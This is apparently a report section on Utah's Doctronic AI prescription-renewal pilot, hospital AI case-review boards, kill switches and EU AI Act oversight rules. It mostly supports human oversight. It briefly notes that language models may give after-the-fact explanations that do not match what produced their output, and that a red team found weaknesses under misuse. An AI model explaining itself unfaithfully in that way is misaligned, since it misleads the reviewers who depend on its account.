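The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and compares them with the records of Surescripts, a service that tracks prescriptions. A chatbot then asks whether the drug is working, whether the patient has side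 effects, allergies or new illnesses, what else they take, and whether they have had the blood tests required for the drug.

If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can renew about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances, and may not start a new drug or change a dose. Patients pay $4. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician.

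The AI must escalate a case that falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information, for example if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point. Doctronic must label each renewal as coming from an AI, and a pharmacist who doubts one can send it to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah.

The label matters because a renewal that the AI authorized can still carry a doctor's name. The agreement protects Doctronic's physicians from state discipline for being the named prescriber on these renewals. Without the label, a pharmacist could easily assume that the named doctor had read the case. Once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, the pharmacist will be the only professional who sees a renewal before the patient gets the drug.

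### Three phases of review

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | Level on Liu and Liu's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy | A3 |
| Three | All later cases | 5–10% of renewals each month | A3 |

In phase three, the AI acts alone and escalates cases according to its own rules. Doctronic must analyze the escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

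Accounts differ on whether the 250 and 1,000 reviews cover all drugs together or each drug class separately. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients, as does *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). But Medical Economics describes a review of the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies both numbers to each group of medicines. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so under the per-class reading physicians would review at least 2,250 renewals before release and 9,000 afterward. Reviewing each class separately would be much safer, because a good record with allergy pills is little evidence that the AI can handle blood thinners.

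It is also unclear how many cases are reviewed in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says 10%, but the agreement requires a review of every case. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the 10% figure may reflect a change, but such a change would remove most of the difference between phases two and three.

The pilot was probably still in phase one in November 2026. Perrone reported in July that physicians were reviewing every refill order and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. Nonalgorithmic described the phases again in November but did not report a move to phase two. The agreement's original 12 months had ended by then, so the state has presumably used its option to extend it once.

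Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies in the program are expected to publish their current phase and the dates they changed phases along with their quarterly reports.

### What Doctronic has to report

Doctronic sends the state a monthly report with the number of renewals its AI accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed with the AI. The report also includes redacted excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic must also report complaints and any harm it learns of from a renewal, and log every decision the AI makes. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

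These duties are stronger than those most of the systems described so far have faced, but the duty to report harm has a gap. A patient who gets sick after a renewal will probably call their own doctor or go to an emergency department, and Doctronic may never hear about it. To find such cases, someone would have to contact patients after their renewals or match the renewals with hospital records.

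### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as lab results. The AI escalated the remaining 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. The table converts these shares into cases per 1,000 requests.

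| What the AI did | What the physician thought | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was necessary | 65 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The second row matters most for safety. It covers about 6.5% of all requests (72% × 9%). If the AI had acted alone, these renewals would have gone to the pharmacy even though a physician wanted more information first.

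This is not an error rate, because the extra information might have shown that the renewal was fine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic rated the disagreements so far as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside red team, which tried to make the system misbehave, found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

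About 69% of the AI's escalations were appropriate, a far higher share than for the sepsis alerts. But physicians thought 258 of every 1,000 requests needed more attention. The AI escalated 193 of these and missed the other 65, about a quarter.

A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned, and often sided with the AI. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians approved. Doctronic has publicly used this figure as its rate of agreement with doctors, but the count is generous. Because the second physician saw only disputed renewals, the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. If the second physician had read every renewal and, like the first, questioned 9% of them, with both questioning the same 3%, both would have approved only 85%.

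The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests many disputed cases were matters of judgment. However, the reviewers worked for Doctronic and relied on a history that its AI had collected. Some of the 91% agreement may reflect automation bias.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, based on the escalations that physicians found overcautious. This would help some of the 87 patients per 1,000 who waited for a physician unnecessarily. It would probably also let through more cases like the 65, unless the AI became better at telling the two groups apart. The state said it was in no hurry for the system to become less cautious. If Doctronic loosens the rules, the May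 figures will no longer describe the system in use, and physicians should again review a new set of cases before release.

### The October figures

Later figures are less favorable. From January through September, patients made 2,317 refill requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, or less than 26%. These figures come from Nonalgorithmic's summary of data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October.

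This is hard to reconcile with the 72% from May. Many requests may have ended before the AI made any recommendation, for example because the patient wanted a drug that wasn't on the list or failed the identity check. "Completed" may also have a narrower meaning than "recommended". The service's effect on access depends on what happened to the other 1,700 or so requests. If those patients quickly saw a physician, the service still helped them, but if most gave up, it improved access much less than the number of requests suggests.

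The reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed nearly 600, that is about 2%, close to the 3% of recommended renewals that neither physician approved in the May data. Requiring both physicians to object keeps the number low, since at the May rate a single physician would have questioned around 50.

Doctronic also says there have been no adverse events. By the rule of three, none in 600 renewals is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.5%, and that limit assumes the company would have heard about every case. Physicians were reviewing renewals before release for at least most of that time, so the record mainly reflects the AI and a physician working together and is poor evidence about what would happen if the AI acted alone.

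The state is using 10 volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor to check the company's results. Volunteers can be competent and independent, but they have limited time, and the state's slides show that it also wants the medical board's help with about 40 new pilot proposals. Perrone reported in July that the program's oversight board consisted of five AI specialists and no doctors. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that the state was expanding into areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

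### From review before release to review afterward

In phase one, a physician who wants a blood test can hold the renewal until the result arrives. In phase two, the physician may not see the need for a test until the patient has picked up the pills. If the May rates held, this would happen with 65 of every 1,000 requests.

That is probably acceptable for many of these drugs. A patient with a 90-day supply of a cholesterol drug loses little if a doctor phones on the third day to arrange a test. It is much less acceptable for a blood thinner in a patient who has begun to bleed. The state has promised the medical board that review in phase two will come "soon after" the prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline in hours or days. A hospital that copied this plan should set a deadline for each drug based on how quickly that drug can do harm.

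Phase three is a much bigger step because if physicians review 5–10% of renewals, they will see only about 3 to 6 of those 65 cases. At the pilot's pace through September, a 10% sample would be no more than about 7 renewals a month, or 80 a year. Even if all 80 were sound, up to about 4% of the rest could be unsafe. A fixed minimum number of reviews would protect patients better than a percentage until the number of renewals grows, which may happen once the AI works alone.

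The agreement also doesn't specify how well the AI has to perform before it advances, though it lists what to measure, including the rate of agreement with physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce did set minimum agreement rates for a second renewal pilot, run by a company called Legion. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review before release, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterward.

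Legion can therefore have at most 4 disagreements in its first 250 requests. At Doctronic's May rate, physicians would question about 22 of 250 recommended renewals. Doctronic would miss Legion's standard even at its preferred figure of 97%. The two companies may count agreement differently, so this doesn't prove that Doctronic is less safe than Legion. A hospital should set its pass mark before it sees the results, because afterward it is tempting to accept whatever the AI achieved.

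If the company employs the reviewers, a pass mark gives them a reason not to disagree with the AI, because each disagreement brings their employer closer to failing. Outside physicians should therefore do a blinded second read of at least a sample of cases.

### The call for suspension

The strongest argument for the pilot is that many people have trouble getting a prescription renewed. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine. The company and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 people die each year in the United States because they don't take their medication as prescribed.

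That number overstates what a refill service could achieve. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including cost. People who forget their pills or stop because of side effects need different help. In its three-month update, the state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support for several languages. It planned to measure most benefits in the later phases.

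Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state, learned about the pilot only after it had begun. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter on April 20 asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, watch for side effects and new drug interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. Otherwise, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months.

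The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. The state invited the board to look at the data and comment on future proposals.

This is a good answer about phase one, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, that the AI would eventually renew prescriptions without a physician. Suspension in April would have protected few patients, because physicians could still stop a bad renewal. The board's objection will carry much more weight when the state decides on phase two. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, which could have a say in that decision.

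In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to terms of service in which Doctronic denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its slides for the board list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

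### Data the system does not see

In August 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions raised a criticism in JAMA Internal Medicine that better escalation rules alone can't resolve. Nonalgorithmic quotes their main point: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They noted that public documents do not show that Doctronic's AI can see a patient's lab results or doctors' notes.

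Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes, and a recent blood test shows their kidneys are getting worse. The patient tells the chatbot about the test but doesn't know the result was bad. Surescripts shows regular refills at the same dose. Nothing looks unusual, so the AI renews the drug with high confidence.

The later checks could easily miss the problem too. The pharmacist may have only the record of past refills. A physician who reviews the case before or after release sees what the AI collected and may well approve the renewal, which the state would count as agreement. This seriously limits what the 91% figure shows, because the physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. They could ask for a missing lab result, as they did in some of the disputed cases, but they couldn't object because of a diagnosis that neither they nor the AI knew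 about.

The state's May memorandum acknowledges much of this. It lists other facts that a refill record can miss, such as a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant, a pregnancy, or a doctor's decision to stop a drug that is still listed as active. It also says that such information matters most in the long-term care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

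The defense of the program is that doctors often renew prescriptions with little information too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results, and telehealth doctors often lack a patient's earlier records. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without a doctor's authorization. These are fair reasons not to compare the AI with an ideal doctor. But an emergency refill covers a short gap, while Doctronic can provide 90 days at a time, and a pharmacist may know the patient.

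The memorandum rejected a requirement that Doctronic obtain each patient's health record or have the patient speak with a clinician by video, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the pilot might help these people most. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note the reason if they decline.

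One of the memorandum's arguments for the softer rule is weak. It says the drug list excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring, but the list in the agreement includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug. Nonalgorithmic points out that both need blood tests for safe use. The memorandum itself later proposes lab requirements for several drugs on the list.

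Those requirements are the most useful part of the document because they stop a renewal when data are missing. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, Doctronic would need current lab values on file before releasing a refill. The chatbot would also have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. A physician would see the patient after about 90 days and then twice a year. The state also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

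An AI can't act on a bad kidney test result it never receives, but it can refuse to renew metformin until it has a recent result. Applying this rule to every drug that needs blood tests would send more patients to a physician, especially those without a regular doctor. Unless Doctronic helped patients get tested, its AI would most often turn away those with the worst access to care.

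## Committees that review AI cases afterwards, and how many hospitals have them

In the last phase of Utah's pilot, physicians will review a monthly sample of prescription renewals that have already gone to the pharmacy. A hospital can have a case audit board do the same kind of review. Many hospitals have an AI committee, but these committees may approve tools and read performance reports without reviewing individual patients' cases. There is little evidence on groups that do review cases, and most of it concerns AI that advises clinicians, not AI agents.

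### Choosing and reading the cases

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) report in *AI Safety in Health Systems* that health systems have no widely adopted practices for protecting patients once clinical AI is in use. Their white paper draws on a September 2025 workshop with health systems, AI developers and regulators.

They recommend that each tool have one owner who knows the clinical work it affects and another who knows the technology. A separate governance team should oversee the people who deploy the tool, with no shared members if possible. The same separation makes sense for a board. The owners can answer its questions, but people who pushed for a tool shouldn't decide whether it is safe. For an agent that messages patients, the board might include a physician and a nurse who answer such messages themselves, a pharmacist, a patient safety specialist and someone who can read the agent's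 logs.

The errors a board finds depend on where it gets its cases.

| Source of cases | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | How common errors are | Rare errors, unless the sample is very large |
| Cases the AI flagged | Whether staff responded, and how well | Errors that came with no warning |
| Overrides | Faults that clinicians noticed, and sound actions they blocked | Errors that clinicians accepted |
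| Complaints and safety reports | Harm that patients or staff noticed | Harm that nobody connected with the AI |
| Disagreements between clinician and AI | Errors by either one | Cases in which both made the same mistake |

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how staff at a hospital in Britain's National Health Service studied cases in which clinicians and a fracture-detection AI reached different conclusions, and used the lessons in a checklist for later AI projects. Reviewing such disagreements is an efficient way to find errors because at least one side is usually wrong. But a clinician must also have judged the case, so this method can't be used for an agent that works alone.

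Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, propose reviewing an AI tool ahead of schedule when complaints rise, patterns of overrides repeat or concerns about one group of patients persist. They would also review a tool after a significant change to its model, vendor, data or degree of autonomy. They want a named person outside the team that runs the tool to be able to demand these reviews. This last condition seems the most useful, since a team that depends on a tool has reasons to explain complaints away. Liu and Liu say the proposal still needs testing.

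The board also has to decide what its reviewers see. In Utah, physicians judged renewals largely from information the AI had collected, and the two physicians who rechecked Sentinel's ratings could read its reasoning. A board can avoid both problems by giving reviewers the full patient record and hiding the AI's explanation until they have reached their own view. It should also withhold the outcome at first, because a reviewer who knows that the patient ended up in intensive care will probably judge the same decision more harshly. Reviewers still need to learn the outcome later, since it may reveal an error that looked reasonable at the time.

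If each case takes 15 minutes to read properly, a sample of 50 takes 12.5 hours, or 25 hours in total if two people read every case independently. No committee can do that in a meeting, so members would have to read the cases beforehand and discuss only those in which someone found a problem or the two readers disagreed.

How often the board should meet depends on how quickly errors accumulate. The agent in the invented example makes four serious errors a month that it doesn't flag. About 12 of these could accumulate between quarterly meetings, and a small random sample of cases would probably miss them all.

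Hospitals could get larger samples by pooling their results. According to Joyce and colleagues, the American College of Radiology already collects outcome data on certain AI tools automatically from participating organizations, and can spot trends faster than any one of them could. If 60 hospitals each reviewed 50 random cases, they would have the 3,000 needed to show that harm occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000. But the total would mean little if the hospitals had set up the tool differently. The four health systems that tested Epic's sepsis model, for example, used different alert thresholds.

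### The morbidity and mortality conference

Doctors reviewed cases afterward long before hospitals used AI. At a morbidity and mortality conference, clinicians from one department discuss patients who died or had serious complications. A doctor who treated the patient usually presents the case, and colleagues ask what went wrong and what they should change. The conference is mainly for learning, and other hospital bodies handle discipline.

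A conference normally discusses a case because the patient did badly. That criterion would be too narrow for reviewing an AI agent. If an agent tells ten patients with chest pain to wait until morning, perhaps one of them comes to harm. A conference might discuss that patient, if anyone noticed the agent's part in the harm, but would have no reason to look at the other nine.

A doctor who presents a case can explain what they knew and why they acted. For an agent at level A3, there may be no such person, so the board has to reconstruct events from the logs. Asking the AI to explain itself afterward is a poor substitute for a doctor's account, because language models can produce plausible explanations that don't match what led to the output.

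Software errors are often easier to trace to other cases than human errors are. An agent that misreads one type of lab report will probably misread others like it, whereas a tired doctor's mistake may never happen again. A board that finds such an error should have someone search the logs for similar cases, which could uncover dozens. The hospital can also restrict what the agent may do for all patients that same day.

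A small hospital may not have enough AI cases or staff for a separate board. It could review AI cases at its existing conference, as long as someone also draws a random sample of them. Liu and Liu similarly suggest that smaller organizations use existing advisory bodies and shared regional resources.

### How Duke Health reviews AI safety reports

Duke Health, the home of Sepsis Watch, reviews AI cases through its ordinary patient safety system. Joyce and colleagues describe the process, and one of them, Economou, works in Duke's AI evaluation and governance program.

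Duke's review of an AI case starts when someone reports a safety event. The reporting system includes a flag for events that involve AI. If a report has the flag, a clinician who specializes in AI cases and a central monitor from the AI governance team join the usual review. They work with the tool's clinical owner and its model owner to find the root cause. The clinical reviewer then records what happened, how severe it was, what caused it and what Duke should change. If staff averted harm or none occurred, the record also covers the potential for harm. The two owners make the changes, and the most serious events go to the leaders of AI governance.

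Complaints that aren't about safety events, such as a tool being hard to use or treating some patients unfairly, go into a separate database. Duke's dashboards then show how many problems each tool has had, where they occurred and how severe they were.

This counts as case review because someone reads what happened to a particular patient and looks for the cause. Including near misses is a good choice, since they are more common than injuries and can expose the same fault. Using the existing safety system also spares nurses and doctors a second reporting form.

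The main weakness of these committees is that they review a case only if someone reports it and the AI's involvement comes to light. According to the white paper, patients often can't tell that AI played a part in their care, staff may not know which of their tools use it, and the reporting system can miss an error that a tool makes consistently. Joyce and colleagues don't mention randomly sampling unreported cases. If Duke's new phone agent treated a chemotherapy patient's fever as a scheduling matter and the patient went to another hospital's emergency department, Duke's reviewers might never hear of it.

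The white paper also doesn't report how many events staff have flagged, what the reviewers found or which tools Duke changed. The number of flagged events would be hard to interpret on its own, because it can rise when a tool gets worse or when staff learn to use the flag. Readers would learn more from knowing how many reviews led to a change and whether the same type of error came back afterward.

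Hospitals can also share reports with each other. In August 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organization, expanded its reporting network to let healthcare providers report AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network could reveal a fault that each hospital has seen only once, but it still depends on someone noticing the error.

### Committees that approve tools or watch dashboards

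Joyce and colleagues describe the Data and AI Governance Workgroup at Bryan Health in Nebraska, which reviews proposed tools before they are introduced rather than cases afterwards. The workgroup first decides whether a tool needs a full review. If it does, five groups assess it: clinical, technology and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each group uses its own set of 12 questions, and the workgroup combines their findings into one risk profile for the team that will introduce the tool.

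Such a review can keep a bad product out of the hospital, but because its 60 questions are asked before launch, it can't show how a product affects patients afterward. When the white paper came out in March 2026, Bryan was still working out criteria for ongoing oversight, including monitoring value and return on investment.

Other hospitals also put in much of their effort before launch. In *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review), Neal Chawla of WakeMed in North Carolina says the hospital begins with small pilots among interested clinicians and considers errors, invented facts and bias. WakeMed had not yet used any AI that reached patients without a human in between. At Parkview Health in Indiana, Mark Mabus sorts tools by risk.

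A committee that monitors a tool through dashboards after launch sees totals rather than individual cases. Suppose an agent's error rate stays at 2%, but its typical error changes from a wrong parking instruction to a missed report of chest pain. A dashboard that tracks only the error rate would show no change. Detecting it would require reading cases or using a dashboard built on reviewed cases. Duke's dashboards sort events by severity, so they could show the change if staff had reported the missed chest pain.

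A hospital's managers can therefore learn little about a committee's work from a title such as "AI oversight committee". They could learn more by asking the committee which cases it read last month and what it changed as a result.

### Switching a tool off

A board's findings matter only if someone can act on them. *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), a panel discussion summary from the American Hospital Association, the main US hospital trade group, states that "governance that can't say no isn't governance". It recommends giving oversight real authority and holding meetings often enough to keep up with the technology.

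Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reported in September that Parkview's Hasan Ahmad and other health technology leaders want an AI tool's kill switch designed before the tool launches. UCHealth can shut off its administrative agents immediately and keeps full audit logs and real-time performance dashboards, according to Awesome Capital. The logs and dashboards help staff decide when to shut off an agent and work out afterward what it did.

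Building the switch is probably easier than deciding who may use it and when. Joyce and colleagues recommend setting safety thresholds before launch, with a plan to pause the tool if it crosses one. For tools that have a high impact or that patients can't realistically avoid, Liu and Liu would give representatives of patients and clinicians a formal power to pause the tool or require the hospital to reconsider it. They distinguish this shared power from a veto by any one patient or clinician.

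A board that meets once a month can't respond in time if an agent starts giving dangerous advice on a Saturday night. Someone on call needs the authority to pause the agent without asking permission. The board could then decide whether to restart it. It seems right to make the agent easier to stop than to restart, because restarting it by mistake can injure patients, whereas an unnecessary pause usually wastes staff time.

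Taking a tool offline still demands substantial staff time, so Joyce and colleagues call for a substitute workflow that staff can use in the meantime. At Mount Sinai, Sofiya saved an estimated 265 nursing hours over six months, or about two hours per weekday. If the hospital switched it off, nurses would have to spend those two hours calling patients about the next day's procedures. A hospital that had already cut the nursing hours would be under pressure to leave a faulty agent running.

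At least one hospital's AI committee has used this power. In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's clinical AI committee deactivated Epic's sepsis model because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alerts. Samuel Finlayson, Adarsh Subbaswamy and colleagues, including the committee's chair, described the case in a 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine.

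That tool was fairly easy to switch off. Staff could see that something was wrong because the alerts came to them, and the model only gave advice, so nurses and doctors could keep treating patients without it. An agent that wrongly reassures patients produces no burst of alerts. Switching it off can also leave tasks half finished, such as a call back it promised or a visit it canceled but has not yet rebooked. The shutdown plan should list open tasks and name someone to complete them.

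UC Davis Health's decision to drop the BioButton is a different kind of example because it ended only a pilot. Hospitals have little reason to publicize such decisions, so published cases can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

### What US hospitals report about monitoring

The best national figures come from an American Hospital Association survey run with funding from the US health department. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic health record, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI here means software that classifies patients or gives them a risk score, such as a sepsis model, so the figures don't cover AI agents as such.

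The table shows how many of the hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it in 2024.

| Type of evaluation | All or most models | Some or few models | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Of these hospitals, 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after launch (the two shares in the table add up to slightly less because of rounding). But only 58% covered all or most of their models, or about 41% of all hospitals, including those with no predictive AI. The 2023 survey didn't ask about evaluation after launch, so its results can't be used for comparison.

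The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology, typically the chief information officer. Some of them answered "don't know" when asked whether anyone checks the models after launch. At those hospitals, a clinician who notices a problem may not know whom to tell.

The survey also asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. The most common answer was a specific committee or task force (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), a clinical decision support committee (56%), a senior executive (55%) and technology staff (41%). About three-quarters named more than one, and 3% said none of these.

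Several accountable groups can catch more problems than a single group would, but each may assume that another is reading the cases. Joyce and colleagues found that in practice it is often unclear who is accountable for an individual tool. The 66% may also represent far fewer committees than hospitals, because hospitals could count a committee of their parent health system. More than three-quarters of the hospitals that answered belonged to such a system, and one committee could serve 20 of them.

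None of these figures shows how many hospitals have a case audit board. Chang and colleagues don't report whether anyone read individual cases, how often committees met or whether they could switch a tool off. A hospital that checked a model's accuracy once a year could truthfully report that it evaluated the model after launch. The share of hospitals that review AI cases could also be higher than the share with a dedicated committee, since a hospital could review them through its patient safety department, much as Duke does.

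Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to correct for differences such as size and location, but hospitals that take AI oversight seriously may have been more willing to answer. Hospitals outside large systems are the least likely to use predictive AI (37%, compared with 86% of system members) and are also less likely to test it locally for accuracy and bias.

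The fastest-growing uses were administrative. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. A clinical committee may see no reason to review such work, even though a scheduling error can delay a cancer patient's infusion.

Much has changed since the survey closed in September 2024. At that time, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI in their health records and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The American Hospital Association (2026) also included AI questions in this year's survey. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification that, according to HIT Consultant, covers safety monitoring. It may encourage more hospitals to check their AI tools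 after they start using them.

Lack of money may limit these committees. Advisory Board (2025) summarizes a late-2025 survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market research firm. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 budget for technology quality or safety on AI governance and safety. The figure was 6.8% for large health systems and 2.3% for small hospitals. At 2.3%, a small hospital with a $1 million technology quality or safety budget would have $23,000 for the year, which wouldn't pay for a half-time nurse to read cases.

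### What the research literature shows

Researchers recommend monitoring far more often than they document it. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) described the evidence on specific methods as sparse, and two reviews from 2026 suggest that it still is. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 earlier reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring after launch but agreed little on what to measure, which result should trigger action or what the action should be. Evidence from AI in routine care was scarce. The 25 reviews may also draw on many of the same studies, so the number that recommend monitoring does not measure how well it works.

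In July, the same lead authors published a review of individual studies, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues' *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026). It covers 18 studies or reports, drawn from a search of four databases for research published up to February 2026. Only some followed AI in live use. Others tested it in the background or examined how ready hospitals were to oversee it. The live evidence came mostly from wealthy countries and disproportionately from radiology. Monitoring was more useful when it was tied to a way of correcting the problems it found, which supports giving a board the power to order changes.

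Eighteen is small for a technology that most US hospitals use, but it is the number of publications, not of hospitals that monitor their tools. El Arab and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work and did not systematically search vendors' documents or hospitals' own reports. Their criteria would have excluded the account of Duke's safety reviews because it appeared in a white paper. Few hospitals have a reason to write up routine case review for a journal, especially if it found nothing unusual.

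In November, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reported on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", a claim that also calls for caution. The article doesn't name the review or its authors, so the finding is difficult to check.

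Even if the count is right, the conclusion is too strong. A paper about developing and launching a tool may leave out the committee that took over later. The 12 studies are also too few to support a claim about hospitals in general. Even if they were a random sample of deployments, which they almost certainly aren't, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with a true rate of up to 22%.

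Mount Sinai and Kaiser are also clear counterexamples, since both have continuing clinician oversight. Nurses at Mount Sinai review every call that Sofiya makes, and Kaiser's remote nurses check that someone has responded to each deterioration alert, although neither arrangement is a case audit board. The review may well be right that hospitals rarely write such arrangements into their plans for a new tool. To find out how many have them, someone would need to ask hospitals how many AI cases their clinicians read in the past year, how they chose those cases and what they changed.

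## What laws and professional bodies require

Mount Sinai and Kaiser chose to have nurses check their AI systems, and another hospital could choose not to. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in all industries, will leave hospitals there less choice because it requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The United States has no equivalent, and its hospitals follow a mix of state laws, federal device rules and voluntary guidance. Doctors' groups and policy advocates there disagree about whether an AI should ever treat patients without a clinician supervising each case.

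### Duties for makers and hospitals in the EU

Article 14 of the Act covers the design of a high-risk system. The maker must build it so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias by name, as something overseers must be able to stay aware of. A legal analysis by Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, suggests pause and override controls and confidence indicators as ways to comply. (SaMD is software that counts as a medical device, and MDR is the EU's Medical Device Regulation.)

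Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks.

The word "authority" could matter to nurses like Adam Hart, who saw that fluids could endanger his patient but had to defy a colleague to withhold them. If a hospital named bedside nurses to oversee a sepsis model, it would have to let them act against the model's advice. But the hospital could name a doctor instead, which would do little for the nurses.

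A hospital AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale (class IIa, IIb or III under the Medical Device Regulation), or it can have a use that the Act lists, such as the triage of emergency patients. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI to be high-risk, including diagnostic imaging tools, clinical decision support and patient triage algorithms. They place appointment scheduling in the minimal-risk group, which has no specific legal requirements. Chatbots that give general health information are limited-risk, and the main requirement is to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

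This leaves a gap for AI agents, because those that act alone mostly do administrative work. A phone agent sold for scheduling might stay in the minimal-risk group even though some callers will mention a fever or chest pain. The hospital would then have no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most diagnostic AI in hospitals will fall under the later date. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, but Shojaei and colleagues found that it does not specifically require human oversight.

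Hospitals would benefit from the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

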